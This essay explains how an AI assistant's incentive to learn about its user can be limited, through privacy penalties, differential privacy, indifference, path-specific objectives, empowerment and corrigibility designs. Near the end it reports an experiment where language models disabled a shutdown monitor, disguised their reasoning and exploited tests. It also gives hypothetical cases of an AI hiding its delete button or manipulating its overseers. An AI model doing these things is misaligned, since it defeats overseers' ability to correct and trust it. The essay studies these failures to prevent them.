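At λ = 2, Rob doesn't look at the sleep data when booking a hotel but does before choosing a flat, so a price doesn't stop Rob from looking when enough is at stake. A hard limit of B = 1 would let Rob read the message but never the sleep data, whatever it was choosing.

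The sleep data adds only 0.5 because Rob already has most of what it needs from the message. As a system gathers more facts, each one often adds less usefulness but more risk of identification. Krause and Horvitz point out that learning someone's gender roughly halves the number of people they could be. If there were a billion candidates, the user would still be anonymous, but if there were only two, the user would be identified. Suppose Rob's maker has 1,024 customers, and ten yes-or-no facts each split them evenly. The first fact raises a stranger's chance of picking out Alice by about 0.1 percentage points, while the tenth raises it by 50 points, from 50% to 100%.

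Krause and the computer scientist Carlos Guestrin had already shown in 2005 that usefulness has diminishing returns if the facts are independent of one another once we know which page the user wants. Krause and Horvitz prove that one measure of identifiability grows faster as facts are added if the facts are independent and together determine who the user is. Real facts seldom meet these conditions exactly, though the curves in Krause and Horvitz's data had roughly the expected shapes. The value of information to a decision does not always have diminishing returns. In Howard's bidding example, two facts were worth slightly more together than the sum of their separate values.

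These two shapes make the search for a good set manageable. With 31 facts there are over two billion possible sets, and Krause and Horvitz prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best score (unless P = NP). Their own method adds whichever fact improves the score most, repeats this until no addition helps, and then tries removing facts. It guarantees about a third of the best score, provided that scores don't fall below zero. The version with a hard limit has no such guarantee.

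### The search logs and the survey

The method was tested on 247,684 searches made by 9,523 volunteers between December 2005 and January 2007. When the search engine ignored privacy, its gain levelled off at about 1.92 bits after 14 facts.

To find a realistic λ, Krause and Horvitz surveyed people at Microsoft and got 1,451 responses. The survey asked how sensitive people considered their location at different levels of detail, from region down to address, and how much a search engine would have to improve before they would share information that sensitive. Krause and Horvitz counted a doubling in performance as one bit, matched the answers to the search logs, and arrived at a λ of about 5.12.

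At that price, their method chose seven facts, including the user's age group, whether they searched every day and whether they had visited the same site before. These gave about 1.4 bits, nearly three quarters of what was available, and a score of 0.83 after subtracting the cost. Demographic facts alone gave 0.95 bits and scored 0.3. A full list of the topics that a user had read about scored −1.73, probably because such a list often fits only one person. (With scores this far below zero, the guarantee of a third may not strictly have applied.)

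This is good evidence that a service can get much of the benefit of personalisation from a few well-chosen facts. It applies only partly to Rob, because most of the measured privacy loss in this experiment came from the risk that someone could identify the user, and Rob already knows who Alice is. Krause and Horvitz mention that the same formula could instead measure how well someone could guess a particular sensitive attribute, such as sexual orientation, and an assistant would need a measure like that.

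The price of 5.12 is also probably too low for an assistant. For every fact in the survey, more than half of respondents would share it if this doubled search performance, from 82% for age down to 53% for whether they had children. But respondents were told that the engine would use the information for a single search and discard it immediately, which is a much smaller request than letting an assistant build a lasting profile.

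### Adding noise to Alice's answer

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from a result by making the result partly random. A smaller value of its parameter, ε, gives more privacy. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, apply this limit to someone guessing which of two answers a person preferred. Seeing the result can multiply the guesser's odds by at most e^ε, so at ε = 1 someone who starts at 50% can get no surer than 73%.

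Differential privacy has two main forms. In the *central* form, a company collects everyone's true answers and adds noise later, for instance while it trains a model. This protects Alice from people who use or study the finished model, but the company still has her answer. In the *local* form, her phone adds the noise before sending her answer. Only the local form keeps her answer from whoever is learning about her, and it works against Rob only if Rob isn't the program that adds the noise.

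The usual local method is *randomised response*. If Rob asks whether Alice wants the hotel, her phone passes on her real answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, Rob gets the truth 73% of the time. If Rob books only after a "yes", its expected payoff is 0.73 × 18 − 0.27 × 8, or about 11. Booking without asking gives 10, so the value of her answer has fallen from 8 to about 1.

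| ε | How often Rob gets the truth | Value of Alice's answer to Rob | Clean answers that 100,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.0 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 4.9 | 58,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.8 | 82,000 |
| No noise | 100% | 8 | 100,000 |

The last column uses a formula from *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025), which shows that local noise multiplies the effective number of answers by ((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))². A company that studies many people can make up for the noise by asking more of them, but Rob has only Alice to ask. If Rob's behaviour is guaranteed to hardly depend on her answer, it will almost certainly serve her badly.

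Rob could ask her the same thing again, though. If her phone added fresh noise each time, the majority of five answers would be right 88% of the time, and together they would be worth nearly 5. The total privacy loss would also rise to an ε of 5. Her phone can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it, but that doesn't help if Rob asks five different questions about the same thing.

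### Training on ratings in private

Developers can now train models on a crowd's ratings while keeping those ratings private, with fairly little loss in performance. Jiang and colleagues protect people's choices between two answers when a developer trains a language model directly on those choices. Reversing a choice changes the training update in only one direction, so they add noise only in that direction, whereas the usual method adds it in every direction.

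They tested three small models on Anthropic's collection of rated conversations, measuring how often each model favoured the answer that people had preferred. The models favoured it 59.8% to 64.9% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 62.5% to 66.2% without privacy protection. With the usual method, one model reached only 55%, even with the much weaker privacy protection of ε = 16.

This is the central form, so the developer still sees every choice. When Jiang and colleagues instead flipped the choices at random, as the local form would, the three models scored between 1.0 and 3.3 points lower at ε = 1. They did not correct for the flips, so keeping choices from the developer may lower scores by less than this.

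Wu and colleagues did correct for the flips. In their experiment, a small Llama model had a win rate of 53.8% before it learned from people's choices. Training with local noise raised the win rate to 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2, but lowered it slightly at ε = 0.1. A model trained without noise reached 70.4%, but it was trained by a different method, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

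All of these methods hide which answer a person preferred, but not what the person asked. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about switching medication for early-onset Parkinson's. Someone who saw that question might be able to identify the engineer without knowing which answer they preferred. Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole record, adding noise only while they train the reward model. At ε = 0.5, their reward model agreed with people's choices about 59% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for two other private methods.

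Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, also protect the questions. They add noise while learning people's preferences, then use those preferences to build an artificial set of rated answers to public questions. At ε = 2, a model trained on the artificial set had a win rate of 56.48%, compared with 37.02% for one trained on the real data. The improvement probably came from the new answers, which a language model wrote, since noise can't explain it.

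A personal assistant is a harder case because it learns from the same person repeatedly. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomised response works poorly here because it has to divide ε among all of a person's answers. If Alice gives ten answers and wants a total ε of 1, her phone can report her true answer only 52.5% of the time, so no single answer would be useful to Rob.

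Zhang and colleagues developed a central method that averages each person's contributions and removes outliers. They tested it on summaries, with 50 ratings from each of 1,800 people. At ε = 3, the model lost to the version it started from more often than it won. At ε = 8, it won up to 63% of the time, but a guesser's odds can rise almost 3,000-fold at that setting.

### Simpler limits on what Rob may do

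Most people would find a simple rule easier to understand, such as one that lets Rob learn about Alice only by asking her. This rule keeps Rob out of her inbox and lets her refuse to answer. But she may not recognize a question as one. *Privacy Games* (Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan, 2020) describes a hypothetical car insurer that offers customers a free voucher for either a glasses shop or a car race, then raises their premiums for bad eyesight or a love of speed, depending on which they pick.

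In one version of the game, customers lose a fixed amount if the insurer guesses their type correctly. Customers who care little about the voucher pick the one they don't want, while those who value it above some threshold choose honestly and so reveal their type. These customers know that the insurer is trying to learn about them. But if Rob offers Alice a free gym pass or a late checkout to find out how active she is, she may not notice that it is gathering information.

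A limit of one question per booking would stop Rob from interviewing her about her whole life, but it would also give Rob a reason to learn as much as possible from each question. Instead of asking whether she minds stairs, it could have her choose from eight hotels that differ in stairs, noise and distance from the station, and learn up to three bits instead of one. If it can also watch her, a tight limit on questions gives it more reason to do so. Developers could limit the total ε instead of the number of questions. This works because of two rules that Cho and Sun set out: successive values of ε add up, and no later analysis of the noisy answers can weaken the guarantee. Rob would then gain nothing from clever wording, but as the table shows, a strict limit would leave it with very little information.

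*Purpose limits* restrict what Rob may use a fact for. If Alice shares her calendar for arranging meetings, Rob may not use her Tuesday appointment to choose a mattress. But Rob could reach the same conclusion from facts it is allowed to use, such as her requests for a better office chair. In the search experiment, the method picked occupation first but later dropped it because the other facts made it mostly redundant. An AI that is not allowed to know someone's occupation might therefore lose very little. Purpose limits also restrict little if the stated purpose is as broad as "improving your bookings".

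Deleting Alice's messages protects her from later leaks and from anyone who might use them against her. But reading a message is still just as useful for today's booking, so Rob has the same reason to read it. Rob could also delete the message and keep the conclusion that she sleeps badly. Even if it deleted that conclusion, it could infer it again from fifty past bookings for quiet rooms. If Rob had to forget everything after each trip, it would have a reason to look through her inbox before every one.

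Processing data on Alice's own phone keeps it from the company and from other customers. Krause and Horvitz note that this largely swaps a privacy problem for a security problem, since someone could break into the device. Rob's requests to hotels also still leave the phone, and Krause and Horvitz warn that someone could combine harmless details from many requests. This is a reason to choose one small set of facts in advance and never send anything else. If Rob itself runs on the phone, on-device processing doesn't limit the data Rob can use, so it can still predict Alice just as well and has just as little reason to wait for her decision.

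### Who sets the price

A penalty for collecting a fact can remove Rob's reason to collect it, because the penalty changes what Rob is trying to achieve. If reading the message would lower its score, Rob has no reason to look for a loophole. This works only if the penalty also covers what Rob infers. Otherwise, Rob will guess about Alice's back from her calendar instead of reading about it.

A cap leaves the incentive unchanged. Knowing Alice's view is still worth 8 to Rob, so any way of learning it that the rule's author overlooked may be worth up to 8. Adding noise to her answer also leaves him a reason to seek more information. With her noisy answer at ε = 1, Rob expects 11, and reading the old message would raise this to 17.5. Differential privacy protects the answer she gave, but Rob can still learn her view from other sources.

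Someone still has to choose λ or the limit, and it shouldn't be Rob. Rob would have to estimate how much Alice minds, which would again give it a reason to gather information about her. It is also unsafe for Rob to read λ from a setting that Alice can change at any time. In the first table, lowering λ from 8 to 2 is worth 5.5 to Rob on a single hotel, so it would have a reason to persuade her to lower it.

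The company that makes Rob profits from better bookings and will tend to set the price too low. Alice has the best claim to decide, but she can't easily foresee what Rob could infer from each thing she shares, and people get tired of privacy settings. A sensible compromise might be for a regulator to set a hard limit and let Alice choose a stricter one, stored where Rob can't alter it. The survey by Krause and Horvitz suggests why she should have a hard limit available as well as a price. Respondents could say they would never share information of a given sensitivity, however good the search engine became, and no finite λ can represent that answer.

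## Can an AI be built that does not need to know its overseers closely?

Penalties and caps restrain an AI that would still gain from learning about people. Designers could instead try to build one that has little use for such knowledge. Researchers developed most of the relevant proposals for other purposes, such as preventing manipulation or making an AI accept correction, so the proposals' effect on surveillance is largely inferred.

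### Limiting the AI's models of minds

Yudkowsky's *behaviorist genie* is an AI that may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. Arbital, a website about AI alignment, compares it to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. The AI could still be extremely good at engineering, but it would be poor at manipulating its programmers, because that requires a good model of them. It would also be less likely to simulate people in so much detail that the simulations could suffer.

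A behaviourist Rob might know that Alice has cancelled three of her last four hotels on main roads. Her emails would be less useful to it, because it could not work out from their tone that she is worried about sleeping before an interview. The old message in the base example was worth 7.5 to a Rob that understood it and would be worth nothing to one that didn't, while a plain yes or no from Alice would still be worth 8. So limiting Rob's models of minds gives it less reason to read private messages but no less reason to ask her. But Rob could still log every click and cancellation, and it might even need a longer record to predict what Alice will do, because it has no theory of why she cancels.

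Arbital outlines two ways to build such an AI. In the first, the AI may be able to rewrite itself, but it detects when any of its calculations is turning into a model of a mind and uses an approved model instead. This requires a class of human models that is definitely safe and a reliable way to recognise every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans affect. For example, predicting hotel prices may mean predicting what football fans will do. The restriction must also hold when the AI rewrites itself.

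In the second case, the AI cannot improve itself, and its designers understand its algorithms and have made it bad at modelling people. Human monitors might approve each new subject before the AI starts to model it. That would take constant vigilance, and would be very hard if the AI tried to model a new aspect of human life every second.

Either version would find it hard to work out what people want, even when they give it a command. Arbital suggests that the AI might be allowed to model its programmers' intentions in more detail, though not well enough to manipulate them. With this exception, the AI would know its overseers better than it knew anyone else.

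The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that the idea might matter one day, but probably not soon. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, which he thought would take extraordinary coordination and the failure of every more reasonable approach. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. In his view, if an AI is safe only while it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

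### Checking an AI that knows the checker

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make a broader case for research on AI that doesn't model people. Their main argument is that such an AI's work is easier to check. If an AI that knows nothing about people designs a city's transit system, and the design looks good to us, that is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to our approval. They compare the second AI to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

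Suppose half the hotels Rob might propose would suit Alice. She reads each description before agreeing, and accepts 90% of the suitable hotels and 20% of the unsuitable ones. A hotel she accepts then has an 82% chance of suiting her. But if Rob knows her well enough to describe any hotel so that she accepts it, the chance is only 50%, the same as before she checked.

Avoiding human models doesn't remove this problem completely. If people keep rejecting designs that look bad and adjusting the AI until its designs look good, they may eventually end up with an AI that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward deception to be weaker than it would be if the AI modeled human approval directly.

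They also argue that knowledge of people makes software errors more dangerous, and give the example of an AI whose objective has the wrong sign. In the base hotel example, if Rob had this error and knew nothing specific about Alice, it would book nothing, because the hotel is worth 10 to her on average and Rob would be minimizing that value. Alice would lose only Rob's help. If Rob knew her view, it would book the hotel exactly when she didn't want it, for an average result of 0.4 × −20 = −8.

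An AI without human models is harder to use, though. People would have to specify each task precisely in a way that doesn't depend on knowledge of people, which brings back the risks of hand-written objectives. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. An AI that never learned about people would also have to do without much human oversight, because when people inspect an AI's reasoning and correct it, their corrections teach it about them.

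Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether an AI will model humans, because human modelling is best done either very well or not at all. They note that an AI trained in virtual worlds is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

The companies behind today's assistants have mostly made the opposite choice. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. To continue an angry customer's email, it helps to recognise that the customer is angry, what they believe happened and what they want done. Developers don't have to add a component for modelling minds, so there may be no separate one to remove. Learning to predict text also helps explain why language models can guess someone's age or occupation from ordinary comments.

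Designers can still keep a language model from learning much about Alice in particular. How much that protects her is unclear, because a good general model of people makes each piece of information about her more revealing. A Rob that has read millions of emails may need only two of hers to work out what she wants. But it may also know enough about travellers in general to book her a decent hotel without reading any.

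### Indifference to what it learns

An AI could have detailed models of people and still lack a motive to use those models in certain ways. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, began with a problem that arises when an AI's goal depends on what people tell it.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an AI that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what it should value, and it can ask people which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes the deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks with no idea what the answer will be, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it can predict that people will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it prefers not to know. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would want to ask, and would give up some utility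 to make sure the answer was "cake".

This happens because the AI treats the answer as settling what is right, not as evidence about it. The AI then has another reason to study people. Armstrong points out that an AI with a good model of the people it questions could get the answers it wanted by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or phrasing its questions in a certain way.

One remedy is to require that nothing the AI does can change the probability it expects to end up giving each goal. It may still learn a lot by asking, but it can't expect the answer to favour one goal over another. Armstrong shows that this must also hold given any other fact the AI might learn. Otherwise, suppose an AI can make three of one thing or one of another, but doesn't yet know which thing it can make three of. It would avoid hearing that "the moral value is the hard one".

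Armstrong's other remedy is *indifference*, which compensates the AI whenever its goal changes. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, an AI that switches from goal v to goal w has its utility changed from v to

w + E(v | v stays) − E(w | v becomes w)

The second term is the score the AI would have expected on its old goal if it had kept it, and the third is the score it expects on its new one. Suppose Rob is trying to make Alice comfortable and expects a score of 18. She may tell it to save her money instead, and it would expect to score 5 on that goal. If she does, Rob gets a constant bonus of 13, so it expects 18 either way. It therefore has no reason to talk her out of the instruction, avoid hearing it, or learn what would persuade her.

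An indifferent AI also has no reason to want to hear the instruction. *Learning values versus indifference*, another of Armstrong's posts, contrasts this with an ordinary value learner, which wants to learn and to protect the process that teaches it, but may also want to manipulate that process. An indifferent AI wants none of these things. If Alice's messages started landing in a spam folder, Rob would have a reason to look for them if he were an ordinary value learner, but not if he were indifferent. Armstrong tried to combine wanting to learn with not wanting to manipulate, but couldn't get it to work.

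### Cancelling the value of information

In an online exchange about AI control, one participant worried that an AI that learns its values from a person's actions might turn that person into an "optimal morality sensor". The AI would arrange the person's life to produce the clearest evidence of what is right. The proposed remedy was to let the AI learn from people's actions but make it indifferent to what it would learn. Another participant asked whether this could work by calculating the value of information and subtracting it from the AI's utility, so that the AI would gain nothing on balance from information.

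In the base example, booking without finding out gives 10, asking gives 16 and reading Alice's email gives 18 if she doesn't mind. Knowing her view is worth 8, and subtracting that lowers reading to 10 and asking to 8. Rob then gains nothing by reading her email, but it will also never ask her anything, because asking takes up her time and brings no benefit.

Designers could subtract the 8 only when Rob learns by watching. Reading is then worth 10 and asking is still worth 16, so Rob asks. The correction wouldn't have to be exact, since anything above 2 would make asking better than reading. It would also grow with the stakes, unlike the fixed penalty on information discussed earlier. If Rob were choosing a flat, with everything worth ten times as much, the correction would be 80. But the designers would still have to define watching, and Rob could avoid the correction by disguising a test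 as a suggestion.

The participant who proposed indifference also suggested having a separate subroutine or AI gather the information while the main AI remains indifferent to it. *Proper value learning through indifference* similarly recommends an indifferent AI with a separate, adjustable module to control any desire to improve its values. People could inspect or limit one small module more easily than the whole of Rob.

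How much the module watches Alice depends on its objective. If designers reward it for reducing uncertainty about her, it becomes an information-gain learner and may never stop watching. If it asks her one fixed question before each trip, it has no incentive to spy, but it may miss whatever the question doesn't cover.

Indifference also doesn't determine whose instructions count. One commenter objected that an indifferent AI would let a saboteur change its values. Armstrong replied that it would accept changes only through specified processes, such as certain conversations with certain people. If the designers specify those processes badly, Rob will change its goal at the wrong times and have no incentive to prevent it.

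### Removing the motive to influence

*Path-specific objectives* are a more selective method. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them, as with a person's political beliefs. They train an AI to ignore any effect that its actions have on its reward through these parts. When the AI evaluates an action, it assumes that the delicate parts will be as they would have been if it had taken some default action instead.

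In their simplest test, an AI is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the AI can push them into a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person and takes the short way. An AI with a path-specific objective gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it notices and takes the short way. The AI therefore keeps observing the person and acting on what it sees, even though it has no incentive to move them.

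A graph of Rob and Alice, drawn for this example, shows how the motive to influence her and the motive to learn about her come apart:

- Alice's tastes now → her tastes on the trip → how well the trip suits her ← Rob's choice
- Rob's choice → her tastes on the trip

| Arrows removed | Motive to change her tastes | Motive to learn her tastes | Motive to listen to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
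| Rob's choice → her tastes on the trip | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also her tastes on the trip → how well the trip suits her | No | No | No |

A path-specific objective corresponds to the second row. Rob judges the hotel by the tastes Alice would have had anyway, so he gains nothing by changing her tastes. Her present tastes are still connected to Rob's utility, so by the graphical test described earlier, they are worth knowing. In the third row, that connection is gone too, and Rob no longer has a reason to care what she says about the hotel.

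As with the recommender described earlier, taking away the motive to influence Alice can make information about her more valuable. Suppose Rob could praise the hotel until it was worth 10 more to her, so that its value ran from −30 to 70. Booking without learning her view would then give 20, and learning it first would give 0.7 × 35 = 24.5, so her view would be worth the difference, 4.5. If Rob may not count the effect of its praise, the range goes back to −40 to 60, and her view is worth 8 again.

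Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a set of systems recommending articles to ten types of user, whose tastes shifted towards whatever they were shown. Path-specific objectives slowed this shift but did not stop it. They did not noticeably harm accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that an AI is unlikely to damage it by accident. Alice's tastes are not stable if she comes to like whatever Rob shows her, because Rob will then change them without trying to.

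The method also requires a forecast of what would have happened without the AI's influence. Designers can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how tastes normally develop, or freeze tastes as they are at the start. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled option, and it did slightly better than the others in their test. It also requires the most knowledge of people, because someone has to predict how Alice's tastes would have developed without Rob. Freezing her tastes requires only a record of what they were, but the record will go out of date.

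### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant could also help Alice get whatever she wants without finding out what it is. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens to them. For a person in state s, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of the person's actions, S′ is the state they end up in, and I is the information that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If actions have predictable results, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. If Alice holds one non-refundable booking, she has one possible outcome and zero bits of empowerment. If Rob reserves rooms in four hotels and lets her pick, she has two bits.

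In the base example, an empowering Rob would hold the room and leave the decision to Alice. This is as good as asking her, and Rob doesn't have to know or predict anything about her tastes. But she has to make every decision herself.

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person was walled in by four blocks and a robot could move the blocks. One robot tried to infer where the person was going. If it considered only two destinations and one was right, the person always arrived, in 2.57 steps on average. The person arrived 55% of the time if neither was right, and 50% of the time if the robot considered every square. The robot sometimes put a block on the person's destination, and the person then stood beside it and gave no further clues. A robot that instead tried to empower the person got them there every time, but it took 4.8 steps.

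They also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for an approximation of empowerment. The added reward helped mostly by keeping the craft stable. When the researchers gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have left fewer options open.

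### When more influence means more reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version called *effective empowerment*. It measures how much influence people's actions have as they really behave, not the most influence they could have. Writing ℰ for the total over time, with later influence counting for less, they prove that if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

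√ℰ ≤ (β / e) × J

where J is the person's average reward, β is how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.72. Greater effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. If it quadruples, the minimum doubles.

The theorem's main assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. It averages over all of these goals, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular person will do well. If Alice only ever wants one of three quiet hotels, Rob could raise the average by giving her access to a hundred noisy ones. The theorem also assumes that every state can eventually be reached, and that the person's tendency to choose better actions follows a particular mathematical rule.

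Myers and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which an assistant helps a simulated human cook. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
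| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but the random assistant matched or beat reward inference in two of them, so this was not a strong test against assistants that learn what people want. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They also acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what people want. Having a child leaves a couple with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having a child for that reason.

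*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to language models. The researchers trained coding assistants to write only the easily predicted parts of a program and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. A language model estimates how likely each continuation of a human-written program is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest one that is still likely enough. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them.

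Such an assistant might fill in Alice's name and travel dates and let her choose the hotel. It decides what to leave to her by predicting what she would do. Ellis and colleagues based these predictions on other people's programs, so their assistant needed no data on the individual user. If Rob based them on Alice's own history, it might learn to predict her choice of hotel as easily as her name, and fill in the hotel too. Better surveillance would then leave her fewer decisions, as it did with deference.

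### What empowerment still requires, and what it reveals

A Rob that maximises the first kind of empowerment doesn't need to know θ, because the number of outcomes Alice can bring about doesn't depend on which one she wants. But it still has to know what she can do. The robot on the grid knew where the person was and which squares they could step onto. Rob would likewise need to know whether Alice can climb stairs, what she can afford and whether she reads her messages. She may consider some of these facts more private than her taste in hotels.

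Effective empowerment requires more information because it depends on how people actually behave. Myers and colleagues list as a main limitation of their method that it needs access to the person's actions, which may be hard to observe. What Alice wants, θ, also affects what she does, so θ is again connected to this Rob's utility and may be worth learning as a clue to her behaviour.

Empowerment can also reward influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two robots helping a person who has one of four goals and three moves. The first robot lets the person flip any of seven useless switches but blocks all four goals. The person has eight options on each move, including doing nothing, so there are 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second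 robot freezes the switches and lets the person achieve any of the goals, which gives only 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore act like the first robot.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that measures how likely a person would be to achieve each of many possible goals if they tried. It doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it does need a model of how people behave when they have each one. If Alice gives up on any booking that takes more than five minutes, a hotel with a ten-minute form is not really available to her, and the AI has to know that about her. The AI would still have an incentive to learn about Alice, but more about her abilities and habits than her wishes.

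Even if Rob never tries to learn what Alice wants, its help may make her goals easier for others to discover. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the better people are at achieving their goals, the more an observer is guaranteed to learn about those goals from what happens. If Alice can get any of four hotels by picking it, where she stays shows which one she wanted, whereas it would reveal nothing if her choices had no effect. With two possible goals, each achieved 90% of the time, the observer learns at least 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. So a Rob that helps Alice without studying her still leaves an informative record for anyone who wants to, including the company that makes Rob.

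The reverse doesn't hold, because an observer can learn people's goals even when people never achieve them. Suppose Rob always sent people who wanted the city centre to the suburbs, and people who wanted the suburbs to the city centre. Anyone who knew this could tell where people had wanted to go from where they ended up. The ease of inferring people's goals from outcomes is therefore a poor measure of how well an AI serves them.

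*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that empowering a user can also disempower bystanders, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which this happened in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments. If Rob holds four rooms for Alice, her colleague Ben may not be able to get one. To avoid this, Rob would have to keep track of Ben as well.

### Accepting correction without uncertainty

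The designs described so far change an AI's incentive to learn about its overseers. Another approach is to let the AI learn freely but make sure it still accepts correction, which would prevent the problem of fully updated deference.

One approach is to give the AI *incomplete preferences*. An agent has incomplete preferences if there are outcomes it can't rank, even when one of them is slightly improved. For example, someone may be unable to choose between two careers, and still be unable to choose when one of them offers £100 more. Thornley (2025) proposes an AI that compares only futures of the same length. It has no preference between being switched off today and next year, so it won't give up anything to delay being switched off.

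Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that this can make an AI perform worse and doesn't fully ensure that it accepts correction, because the AI treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. If Rob had a one in a million chance of surviving deletion, it might plan as though it definitely would.

Hudson instead modifies an AI's existing goal. The AI first gets the ability to refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent one. Its reward for each action is the score it would expect from that action if it refused all corrections, whether or not it does refuse them. It also gets a small bonus for accepting them. It receives both the reward and the bonus as soon as it chooses the action, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect more later.

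Suppose Rob, an AI, expects a value of 18 from booking a hotel if it ignores Alice's corrections, but only 12 if it accepts them, because she may delete it before it finishes. Rob could also hide the delete button first, but the effort would reduce the value from 18 to 17.

| What Rob does | Original goal | Modified goal |
|---|---|---|
| Books and ignores corrections | 18 | 18 |
| Hides the button, books and accepts corrections | 17 | 17 + bonus |
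| Books and accepts corrections | 12 | 18 + bonus |

With the modified goal, Rob does best by going ahead with the booking and letting Alice stop it. This is true even if Rob already knows exactly what she wants, so watching her no longer makes it less willing to accept correction. The method relies on interference taking the AI some effort. If Rob could hide the button with no effort, it would be indifferent between hiding it and leaving it alone.

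Hudson tried this on three language models, using prompts and no extra training. The models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when they could. With the modified goal in the prompt, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But they still tried to cheat 92% of the time.

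The cheating continued because the method is meant to stop the AI from resisting correction while leaving its other actions the same as under the original goal. So if reading Alice's email was the best way to choose a hotel before the change, it still is afterwards. The same is true of Thornley's proposal as long as Rob ranks futures of equal length by how well they satisfy Alice.

Both designs remove one reason to watch her. A Rob that gains nothing by avoiding deletion has no use for advance warning, so it doesn't need to monitor what she says about replacing it. With Hudson's modified goal, Rob has no reason to resist if she tells it through an approved channel to stop reading her email, but she would first have to know that it was reading her email.
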